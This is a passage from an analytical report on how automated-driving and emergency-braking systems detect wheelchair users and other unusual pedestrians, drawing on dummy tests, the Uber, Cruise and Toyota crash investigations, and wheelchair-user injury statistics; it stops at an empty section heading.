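Reflective strips help human drivers because the moving joints form a pattern that people quickly recognise as someone walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have registered the strips on black clothing as a "segmented form" rather than a complete human one. The tests measured only the cars' speed and position, so they could not show how the detectors classified the dummy.

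The explanation fits the CX-5, which did not brake for the dummy in reflective strips but did brake for the one in the jacket, a single bright area. It fits the CR-V less well, because that car did not brake for the jacket either. A bright jacket above black trousers may have looked like half a person. Glare is another possible reason, because reflective material sends headlight beams back toward the car and could overexpose part of the camera image. Testers could distinguish the effects of glare and segmentation by covering the whole dummy in reflective fabric, which would keep the glare without visually dividing the body.

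Two of the three systems also had radar. Subaru's usually uses only a pair of cameras, so the two with radar were probably in the cars that kept hitting the dummy. Perhaps these systems, like SMIRK, brake for an object detected by radar only if the camera confirms that it is a pedestrian.

### The same question with real workwear

Road workers usually wear their reflective strips on bright orange or yellow fabric. Kidd and Spivey thought the fabric might preserve the human outline, but left the question to future research. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the motoring organisation AAA, partly answered it. AAA dressed an adult dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that met ANSI Class 3, a US standard for high-visibility clothing. It then tested four cars at 40 kilometres per hour, with five runs per condition and no street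 lighting at night. The table gives the number of runs in which each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, standard clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

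At night, the Accord responded in three of five runs with the dummy in standard clothing, but it neither warned nor braked in any of the five with the dummy in high-visibility clothing. The totals suggest that workwear makes no difference at night, and the Accord's result is only weak evidence against that on its own. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the standard-clothing runs about one time in twelve. The result is more convincing alongside the IIHS tests, in which another Honda never slowed when the dummy wore reflective clothing.

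By day, the Accord avoided the dummy every time in either outfit. The workwear looked just as unusual then, so unfamiliar clothing cannot be the whole explanation. The problem seems to come from how the material looks under headlights. Bright fabric beneath the strips evidently did not solve it for this car.

These failure rates should not be applied to robotaxis. In a car with AEB, the human driver is supposed to do most of the braking, so manufacturers can set the system to act late and avoid false alarms. At night the Model 3 began to brake only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before the projected impact, and the Camry a little over a second before. Driverless cars have to slow down much earlier, and many also have lidar. But a driverless car that relies on cameras to recognise people could have the same weakness, and its developer would need to test for it.

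### The dummies in official tests

In its standard test, IIHS uses an adult dummy and a child dummy, both in black shirts and blue trousers. AAA's dummy is a common industry model with moving limbs. It represents an average man, 71 inches (1.80 metres) tall and 20 inches wide. A low robotic platform carries it across the road.

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, as issued in 2024, specifies one adult and one child dummy. Both stay upright as they cross the road, stand in it or move along it. Neither uses a wheelchair or wears a costume. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, used targets representing adult and child pedestrians, a cyclist and a motorcyclist in its protocols up to 2025. It introduced new protocols in 2026, which may use different targets.

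Test dummies are standardised so that they look like a person to cameras and radar, survive being hit and give every manufacturer the same test. However, Kidd and Spivey warn that the specifications may encourage manufacturers to design their systems narrowly around the dummy. They recommend adding outfits that change its visibility and apparent shape.

### What a pass establishes

The CR-V's results suggest that a good rating may be a poor guide to how a car responds to other clothing. Before the clothing study, IIHS had rated the CR-V "advanced" for night-time pedestrian protection, one level below the Forester's "superior". The CR-V slowed by 40 per cent for a dummy in black with high beams, but not at all with low beams. It did not brake for the dummy in the reflective jacket, however much street lighting was added.

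A pass shows that a car can detect one particular dummy, in one pose and at one speed, and brake in time. Even that is uncertain, because a car that avoids the dummy in five runs out of five could still have a true failure rate as high as 45 per cent in that test, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A car can also avoid the dummy only narrowly. In one successful daytime run, the Model 3 came within 4 centimetres of the dummy in workwear.

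More runs would reduce the uncertainty about that dummy but would provide no evidence about wheelchair users. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* argues more broadly that even tens of millions of miles on a private track would be little evidence of how a system performs on public roads, which are far more chaotic. A failure on the track is more informative than a pass because it proves that the system can miss a person in conditions that also occur on real roads.

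Tests can still improve cars by giving manufacturers a target. In 2019, earlier versions of AAA's four cars hit the dummy in all 16 night runs, compared with 8 of 20 in 2025 with the dummy in standard clothing. Better sensors and software must account for much of the improvement, but IIHS says manufacturers have been working on night-time performance in response to its ratings. Tests with a dummy seated in a wheelchair might have a similar effect.

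Testing backward movement would be even easier. The platform already carries the dummy along a programmed path, so testers could turn the dummy around and repeat the test. This would provide the comparison missing from Treviranus's account, although a standing dummy would not show how the car responds to a wheelchair.

The United States has no equivalent official test for robotaxis. It has no federal performance standards for automated vehicles either, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). They also have to think of situations that a test with a crossing dummy would not reveal. Zoox described one in a recall report published by NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator. In rare cases, a car that had stopped or was barely moving could set off without continuing to detect a person lying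 right beside it. The problem affected the software on 270 Zoox vehicles.

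## Crash investigations: a pushed bicycle, a person on the ground and a blind pedestrian

After a serious crash, investigators can sometimes obtain a record of how the software classified a person from moment to moment and where it predicted they would go. Treviranus's account of her test includes no such record. The fullest one available concerns the death of Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An automated test vehicle operated by Uber hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night.

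The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from data Uber supplied. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists each class the system assigned to Herzberg and each path it predicted for her. Investigators could check the recorded speeds against the car's factory-fitted recorders, but only Uber's system recorded the classes.

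### What the Uber system recorded

The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar and cameras. It was travelling at 71 kilometres per hour in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead. She had set out from the median, on the car's left, and was walking toward its lane.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
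| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

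The system tracked something at her position until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would walk across the road.

Her actual motion was simple. Judging from the lane widths, she covered about 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds, a brisk walk of about 1.6 metres per second. A predictor that only extended her measured velocity would have shown, several seconds before the crash, that she would enter the car's lane.

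### How the class shaped the forecast

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual report on the same crash, describes how the software used an object's class to forecast its movement. The software assigned a likely goal based on the class, such as travelling along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. It combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using that history and based its forecast on the new class alone.

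The software changed Herzberg's class five times, not counting the switches between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. After most of these changes it predicted that she would stay where she was, because it had no earlier position from which to calculate a speed. When a class lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it had classed her as a bicycle for only a tenth of a second. She had moved about 16 centimetres in that time, which is little evidence of her direction.

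The lost history cannot explain the whole failure, however. The bicycle label then lasted for about a second, until 1.5 seconds before impact. In that time she walked about 1.6 metres sideways, but the software still forecast that she would travel along the left lane. The lane goal seems to have outweighed the motion the sensors measured, so keeping the history through every change of class might not have corrected the forecast.

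The label "other" caused a separate problem because the software assigned unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It therefore took them into account only if they were already in the car's path. It classified Herzberg as "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, while she kept walking.

The label returned at 1.5 seconds, when she was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her to the right. That would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, into the space the car would steer toward. Within 0.3 seconds the plan no longer worked.

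### People outside crosswalks

Even if the software had classified the person as a pedestrian, it would not have given them a crossing goal, because it assigned that goal only near a crosswalk and the closest one was 380 feet (116 metres) away. It could still have predicted a crossing from the person's measured velocity, but only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian.

Whittaker and colleagues describe this as a failure to "recognize" pedestrians outside crosswalks. One passage in the NTSB report supports this reading by attributing the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk. The report's more detailed description of the software suggests a narrower failure, in which the system could label people as pedestrians anywhere but did not assume that those away from a crosswalk might want to cross.

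Uber had reason to expect such crossings. It trained its safety drivers, the employees who sat behind the wheel during tests, to watch for people crossing between junctions, and several drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. A decorative brick path on the median also looked like a walkway, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day along a short stretch of the road, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

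### Did the bicycle cause the misclassification?

Whittaker and colleagues ask whether the system misclassified Herzberg because of the bicycle, and whether it would also misclassify people on scooters and in wheelchairs. The record gives some support to the bicycle explanation. The system labeled her a bicycle for about 2.3 of the 5.6 seconds, including the last 1.2. A pedestrian pushing a bicycle also looks much wider from the side, which could have contributed to the label "vehicle" when she was farther away.

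But the label "bicycle" first appeared when she was about 50 metres from the car. By then the software had already misclassified her for three seconds, using labels that fit neither a person nor a bicycle. Sparse lidar returns at long range may have contributed. Darkness affects cameras more than lidar, and she was wearing a dark coat.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a moving dummy that was pushing a bicycle. Volvo's own AEB either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly, which shows that a pushed bicycle need not prevent a car from responding. The AEB also brakes for cyclists, so it may not have classified the dummy as a pedestrian.

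Uber reran the crash in a simulation using software from September 2018, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. By then Uber had changed how the system tracked objects, predicted paths and braked, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The bicycle probably contributed to the misclassification, but the evidence does not establish that Uber's system would have classified the pedestrian correctly without it. A direct test would compare the same crossing with and without the bicycle, and the NTSB report includes no such comparison.

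Uber's system had only four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other. A wheelchair user has features of at least two of them, so the label could plausibly have switched in the same way. Each switch would have erased the tracking history. For the person who rolls backward into the road, the system would have lost the observations of motion that could correct a wrong first guess.

### Suppressed braking

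The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited its braking to a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required harder braking or a faster build-up, the system suppressed braking for one second. Uber did this to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and it relied on the safety driver to take over if the danger was real. The system did not alert the driver when this one-second delay began.

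After that second, Herzberg was still in the car's path. The system was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 63 kilometres per hour.

Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 70 kilometres per hour. If it had started to brake immediately, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 kilometres per hour, because the braking force would have built up so slowly. If it could have applied the maximum deceleration at once, it would have hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour.

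By the same arithmetic, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 kilometres per hour within its braking limits, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have let it stop without reaching the situation in which Uber's software suppressed braking.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's AEB during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations with AEB, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the others. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they are evidence about braking rather than recognition. In the runs where the car avoided her, it did not have to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk past.

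### The safety driver

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up one second before it, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond.

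The agency also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of employees in each test vehicle from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and notice its failures less often when failures are rare. A human backup is therefore least likely to catch the kind of error that an unusual pedestrian causes, because it comes after many uneventful trips.

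The report lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor and says that methamphetamine may have impaired her judgment. This may help explain why she did not avoid the car, but not why the software forecast that she would stay still or travel along the road when she was walking across it.

### A person on the ground in San Francisco

In the second case, the automated vehicle classified the pedestrian correctly at first. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove about 6 metres with her underneath. She was seriously hurt but survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

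Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator but blacked out much of Exponent's to protect confidential business information. The remaining text gives this sequence of events.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
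|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h; the robotaxi, at 28 km/h, still classifies her as a pedestrian |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| +1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| +3.8 | Its traction control registers her body's resistance to the car's movement |
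| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to its final stop |

Before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi had detected, classified and tracked the woman consistently. Its planner checked whether her path or the Nissan's would cross its own, but not whether the Nissan might hit her. Exponent lists the failure to anticipate that collision as a contributing factor. The system failed to predict motion, though the motion was much harder to predict than in Tempe.

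Exponent doubts that a reasonable human driver could have avoided her. A driver typically needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake. A computer can react faster. Exponent calculates that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane and more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. Yet Exponent also concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and the published text contains no explanation of how both statements can be true.

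### Why the robotaxi moved on

After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi stopped tracking her accurately. It classified her only intermittently and used the wrong position for her when it analyzed its own collision with her. As a result, the software treated the collision as a side impact, although the front of the car had hit her.

The software responded differently to different types of collision, so this error determined what the car did next. For the supposed side impact, the software directed the car to stop in the outermost lane, a manoeuvre presumably meant to get a damaged car out of traffic, instead of making an emergency stop and staying put.

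The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should have kept it still. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the place where the car had stopped. The car then pulled forward, reaching 12 kilometres per hour.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible throughout to a camera on the car's left side. The system briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, and no part of the system had established that a person was there.

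Exponent says that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the decision to drive on, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle like a pedestrian. If so, a better label would not have helped without a correct position. The post-collision failure is closest to a missed detection, because the system had no usable record of where the woman was. But the three categories do not fully describe it, since the software also misjudged the type of collision.

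According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have continued without checking. Even a robotaxi that fails to recognise a person on the ground could follow a similar rule by staying where it is after any collision until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Early accounts of the San Francisco crash either overstated or understated the robotaxi's role. News reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise's communications staff, who did not yet know about the dragging, drafted a statement that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

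Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged her. But Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging when they briefed the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and the federal road safety regulator. They tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent to mislead. Cruise says that the department suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

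Independent researchers have little to work with beyond the two reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman (2024), an academic analysis of the crash and its aftermath, relies mainly on those reports, so it offers an outside interpretation but does not independently confirm what the sensors recorded. Exponent's timeline is probably reliable where video or wheel data support it. Exponent's conclusion that classification played no part in the dragging is harder to check because it depends on software that only Cruise and its consultants could examine.

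Recorded data can also show that a person's account is wrong. In Tempe, the safety driver told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

### A blind pedestrian in Tokyo

An automated vehicle can recognise a person and still hit them. On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, a low-speed automated shuttle, hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, at a pedestrian crossing in the Tokyo Paralympics athletes' village. He had to withdraw from his event.

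Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, said that the shuttle had stopped at a junction and was turning under an operator's manual control, at 1 or 2 kilometres per hour. Toyota later said that the shuttle's sensors had detected a pedestrian who was crossing and activated the automatic brake. The operator also applied the emergency brake, but the shuttle hit Kitazono before it stopped. Japanese news reports said that the operators had seen him and assumed he would notice the shuttle and stop.

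On this account, both the sensors and the operators detected him, but people wrongly predicted how he would move. The braking also came very late. If the speed is right, the shuttle should have needed only about a quarter of a metre to stop, even allowing a third of a second for the brakes to respond.

An automated system that uses posture to infer whether a pedestrian has noticed it, like Gavrila's vehicle in Delft, could make the same mistake. Someone with a visual impairment may face a vehicle without seeing it, and may carry nothing that marks them as blind. A system that predicts pedestrians will yield when they face it would be wrong about them, even if it detected and classified them perfectly. At a crossing, it is safer to assume that the person will keep walking.

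### Why these cases cannot supply a rate

Uber's data from the Tempe crash show its software repeatedly losing tracking history in less than six seconds, which is enough to prove that the weakness is not just theoretical. The data describe only one version of one company's software, and Uber later changed the rule. Other developers have reason to check their own trackers, but the data don't show that those trackers have the same fault.

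The number of crashes is a much poorer guide to how often the mechanism occurs. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test vehicle in 33 of them, and the test vehicle did not hit a pedestrian in any. The list therefore contained no warning of the fault in how the system handled pedestrians. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. On some of those trips the software may have misclassified people without endangering them, because they were not in the car's way or a safety driver took over.

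Cruise described the San Francisco crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such injuries happen at random, one in five million miles is statistically consistent with a true rate between about one in 200 million miles and one in 900,000. The figure also covers every pedestrian the cars met. The risk to a person lying in the road cannot be calculated from it, because nobody has published how often the cars encountered one.

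Published investigations also overrepresent severe injuries and include almost no near misses or successful encounters. Herzberg's death led to a federal investigation, and the San Francisco crash led to an inquiry that reviewed more than 205,000 documents. A car that brakes late for a wheelchair user and misses them by half a metre will rarely receive such scrutiny.

Developers could find every encounter in their driving logs with someone pushing a bicycle, using a wheelchair or lying on the ground, and estimate how often the software lost track of the person, changed their classification or predicted the wrong direction. Reviewers would have to search the raw video and lidar data rather than the software's labels, because a search for "pedestrian" in Uber's log would not have found Herzberg.

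## Injury statistics and wheelchair users' own accounts

Judging whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers for wheelchair users requires knowing how often human drivers kill or injure them. *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) estimated how many wheelchair users died in pedestrian crashes from 2006 to 2012.

Kraemer and Benton could not simply count wheelchair users' deaths, because police reports often leave out the wheelchair. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), the federal census of fatal crashes, relies on those reports and listed 185 of the dead as wheelchair users. A search of newspaper headlines found 107, and only 37 people were on both lists. Kraemer and Benton later found 67 of the other 70 newspaper cases in FARS, which had recorded the death but not the wheelchair.

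### How capture-recapture works

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Suppose a police list contains 19 wheelchair users who died in a city's traffic and a newspaper list contains 11, with five people on both. The police list includes 5 of the 11 newspaper cases, or 45 per cent. If it includes the same share of all such deaths, the total is about 42.

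Kraemer and Benton used Chapman's version of this calculation, which corrects for bias in small samples:

$$N = \frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{20 \times 12}{6} - 1 = 39$$

Here *a* and *b* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of people on both. The lists name 25 different people, so the method adds 14 who are on neither list.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap between the lists. If researchers fail to match two of the five people on both lists, *m* falls to 3 and the estimate rises to 59. The lists must also be independent. If journalists mention a wheelchair mainly when the police report does, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. For example, an overlap of seven would give an estimate of 29.

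With the real lists, the formula gives 528 deaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 409 to 647. Matching errors probably had little effect on the estimate, since nearly all the unmatched newspaper cases were in FARS without a wheelchair code. Two lists alone are not enough to test whether they are independent. The newspaper search also excluded people whose device the article called a scooter, so the true number may be higher.

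### Who faces the extra risk

The estimated death rate is 2.07 per 100,000 wheelchair users a year, 36 per cent above the rate for the whole population. The confidence interval runs from 1.60 to 2.54, so the excess could be anywhere from 5 to 67 per cent. The headline of BMJ's *US pedestrian wheelchair users third more likely to die in car crashes* (2015) gives only the central estimate.

| Group | Wheelchair users, deaths per 100,000 a year | General population |
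|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| Men | 3.95 | 2.15 |
| Women | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Aged 30–49 | 3.10 | 1.63 |
| Aged 50–64 | 2.60 | 1.89 |
| Aged 65 and over | 1.85 | 2.42 |
| Men aged 50–64 | 4.95 | 2.83 |

The lower rates for women and for people over 65 could be due to chance, as could the higher rate for people aged 30 to 49.

The overall comparison does not adjust for age. The published rates imply that more than half of wheelchair users are aged 65 and over, and older pedestrians have a higher death rate. If wheelchair users of each age had died at the same rate as everyone else of that age, there would have been about 510 to 540 deaths, close to the estimated 528. Age could therefore explain much of the 36 per cent difference. Sex has the opposite effect, because most wheelchair users are women, who have a lower death rate. Among men aged 50 to 64, wheelchair users had a 75 per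 cent higher death rate. This result is the most convincing because it compares people of the same sex and similar age.

These rates are also per person, not per road crossed. Someone who rarely goes out has few chances to be hit, so the risk at each crossing could be much higher than the table suggests, including for women and older people.

### What drivers did before the crash

In 146 of the 191 crashes with usable information (76 per cent), the driver made no recorded attempt to brake or steer away. The drivers may not have seen the wheelchair user, whom police listed as "not visible" in 15 per cent of crashes, or they may have noticed the person too late to react. Kraemer and Benton give no figure comparable to the 76 per cent for people on foot, so it cannot show that drivers overlook wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians.

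As many of the crashes happened in daylight as in the dark, so darkness alone does not explain them. Nearly half of those who died at intersections were in a crosswalk.

At least two-thirds of the wheelchair users killed were using powered wheelchairs. Yet *A Literature Review of Wheelchair Transportation Safety Relevant to Automated Vehicles* reports that among Americans whose disabilities limit their travel, about three times as many use manual wheelchairs as powered ones. The difference may arise because people with powered wheelchairs travel farther on the street. A test programme that used only manual wheelchairs would leave out the kind most often involved in fatal crashes.

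### Newer figures

No later study seems to have repeated the US estimate. Naumann, West and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, found that the overall US pedestrian death rate, which the estimate used for comparison, rose by 50 per cent from 2013 to 2022. Whether the rate for wheelchair users rose by as much is unknown.

*Wheelchair pedestrians assert participation and normality but compensate more for mobility barriers* (Boess, Hiemstra-van Mastrigt and colleagues, 2026) cites newer figures for the Netherlands, where an average of 38 users of motorised mobility aids died in traffic each year from 2018 to 2022. That is about 5 per cent of Dutch road deaths, while the team very roughly estimates that wheelchair users are 1 per cent of people in traffic. But more than half of the deaths involved nobody else, and only about a third were collisions with another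 vehicle, so the gap between 5 and 1 per cent is weak evidence of how drivers treat wheelchair users.

### Do automated-vehicle crash reports mention wheelchairs?

US companies must report to the federal regulator within five days when a car under automated control hits a wheelchair user on a public road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets this deadline for crashes involving any "vulnerable road user", a term that includes "persons traveling in wheelchairs". The previous version of the order allowed one day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

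The definition groups wheelchair users with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A company can comply by reporting only that its car hit a vulnerable road user. Any mention of a wheelchair would most naturally appear in the written narrative, which companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. A search of the published reports could therefore miss wheelchair users for much the same reason that a search of FARS did.

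NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) that reports may be incomplete or unverified, that several reports may describe the same crash, and that the totals are not normalised. To calculate a rate from them, researchers need to know how far each fleet drove and how often it encountered wheelchair users. The order covers crashes, so the data exclude near misses.

### Do people who label images overlook wheelchair users?

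Karen Nakamura, an anthropologist who holds a chair in disability studies at Berkeley, says in her conference keynote *My Algorithms Have Determined You're Not Human* (2019) that human drivers constantly run over wheelchair users because they do not recognise them as human. She suggests that this failure may carry over into the training data, arguing that datasets for car vision contain too few wheelchairs and scooters and that the people who train the systems "may be misrecognizing them" too.

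She cites no study of labellers, and her wording is cautious. Kraemer and Benton's data offer some support for the first half of her comparison, about drivers, but do not cover labellers. Drivers have a second or two to notice someone while doing something else, whereas labellers can study a still image and are told to mark every person in it. Labellers may still miss a seated figure behind a parked car, or mark the wheelchair and forget its occupant. But labelling errors do not explain why the nuScenes benchmark leaves out wheelchair users, since its annotators did label them.

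Nakamura's claim would be easy to test. Researchers could take street images of wheelchair users, pair each wheelchair user with a walking pedestrian who appears as large and as hidden, and ask labellers who do not know the study's purpose to mark everyone they see. If the labellers missed the wheelchair users more often, she would be right about labellers.

### Eleven wheelchair users in Delft

Death statistics don't show how people avoid being hit. Boess and colleagues interviewed 11 wheelchair users, seven men and four women aged 19 to 74, in the Dutch city of Delft in the summer of 2023. Five used manual wheelchairs, three electric wheelchairs and three mobility scooters. The researchers approached most of them on the street and asked them to photograph places that mattered to them in traffic. Six also went with the interviewer to a crossing without traffic lights and crossed it as they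 normally would while she watched.

Participants said that sitting low makes them harder to see and lets roadside objects, such as planters, block their view. Some add reflective material to their wheelchairs. Most have trouble turning their heads, and one swung the whole wheelchair left and right to check for cars. One woman said, "Cyclists and pedestrians simply don't take you into account."

At crossings, the wheelchair users interviewed mostly wait until someone has clearly given way. One participant looks for eye contact with drivers and another with cyclists. The interviewer saw two people look directly at a driver and then acknowledge the driver for yielding. With a driverless car, they would have no driver to look at and would have to judge from the car's speed alone whether it had detected them. If the car waited for them to move first, both could remain stopped.

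At the crossing, people could take a direct path with kerbs of 8 and 11 centimetres or a detour along the bike lane to lowered kerbs. Two people took the direct path both ways, two took the detour both ways, and two took the detour out and the direct path back. Some decided in a fraction of a second, so a car could have very little warning of which way a wheelchair user will go, however well it interprets their posture.

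One man on a mobility scooter could not get up the kerb on the far side. He stopped in the road, watched an approaching car, reversed, and then drove at the kerb to mount it. A predictor extrapolating from his normal crossing would have placed him on the pavement by then. Any wheelchair user who meets a high kerb might reverse in the same way. This observation of backward movement in the road is independent of Treviranus's account, and it does not involve foot propulsion.

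The study cannot show how common any of this is. It involved 11 people in one city, only six of whom used the chosen crossing, and the researchers avoided crowded times for safety. It also covered ordinary traffic, so any conclusion about driverless cars is an inference.

### One wheelchair user and a simulator

*Co-Designing Interactions between Pedestrians in Wheelchairs and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes five weeks of remote sessions in which a team designed ways for a driverless car to communicate with a wheelchair user who is deciding whether to cross. The wheelchair user in the sessions was one of the researchers, who uses a powered wheelchair. The team built interfaces for the vehicle, the wheelchair and the street, and tried them in a virtual reality simulator.

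Boess and colleagues cite this work for the observation that wheelchair users check whether an automated vehicle recognises them as pedestrians. That fits the Delft participants' search for eye contact. But one person, who also helped to run the study, cannot represent wheelchair users in general. Someone who uses a manual wheelchair, or who cannot easily turn their head, might need the signal in a different place. A simulator also cannot show whether people would trust such a signal with a real car approaching.

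### How far would driverless cars have to drive?

A rough calculation shows how much driving a comparison with human drivers would need. It rests on these figures:

- Human drivers killed about 75 wheelchair users a year, which is 528 deaths divided by seven years.
- They injured about 1,100 a year. Kraemer and Benton cite an earlier rate of 31.3 non-fatal injuries per 100,000 wheelchair users, and their own data imply about 3.6 million users.
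- Americans drive about three trillion miles a year.

This gives one death per 40 billion miles and one injury per 2.6 billion. If events occur at random and a fleet drives some distance without one, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below three per that distance. To show with the same confidence that its rate is below that of human drivers, a fleet would therefore have to drive three times their average distance between events without having one.

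| Outcome | Human drivers, miles per event | Driverless miles needed with no event | Needed if encounters are five times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 40 billion | 120 billion | 24 billion |
| Injury | 2.6 billion | 8 billion | 1.6 billion |

Robotaxis work in cities, where they probably meet more wheelchair users per mile, so the last column applies a factor of five, which is a guess. Even with that adjustment, the injury comparison would take about eight times the 200 million miles that Waymo had reported by 2026.

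This is also the most favourable case. A fleet that halved the injury rate, instead of reducing it to zero, would need to drive the distance over which human drivers would injure about 20 wheelchair users. That is roughly 50 billion miles, or 10 billion with the factor of five. But hospitals may fail to record wheelchair use, as police do. If hospitals missed half the injuries, all the injury distances would halve.

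Estimating the number of encounters needed requires one more guess, that the average wheelchair user crosses in front of one approaching car a day. That would make 1.3 billion encounters a year, or one per 2,300 miles of driving, and human drivers would injure someone in about one encounter in 1.2 million. A fleet would need about 3.5 million encounters without an injury to show that it does better. Waymo's 200 million miles would contain about 90,000 encounters, or 440,000 with the factor of five.

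Less severe failures, such as late braking, are common enough to measure much sooner. If a fleet met 3,000 wheelchair users and never braked late for one, its rate of late braking would be below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. At one encounter per 2,300 miles, that takes about 7 million miles. For a comparison, researchers would also need to measure how often human drivers brake late, for example by filming crossings that many wheelchair users use.

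## Engineering responses and the evidence that they work

Developers can train the system on more examples of rare pedestrians, or program it to avoid obstacles without identifying them, slow down for anything unfamiliar, or plan for several possible movements. A fleet would need to drive billions of miles before injury statistics could show that it protects wheelchair users. Until then, developers have to judge each fix by whether the system misses fewer people, mislabels fewer of them and predicts their movements more accurately.

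### Training on rare pedestrians

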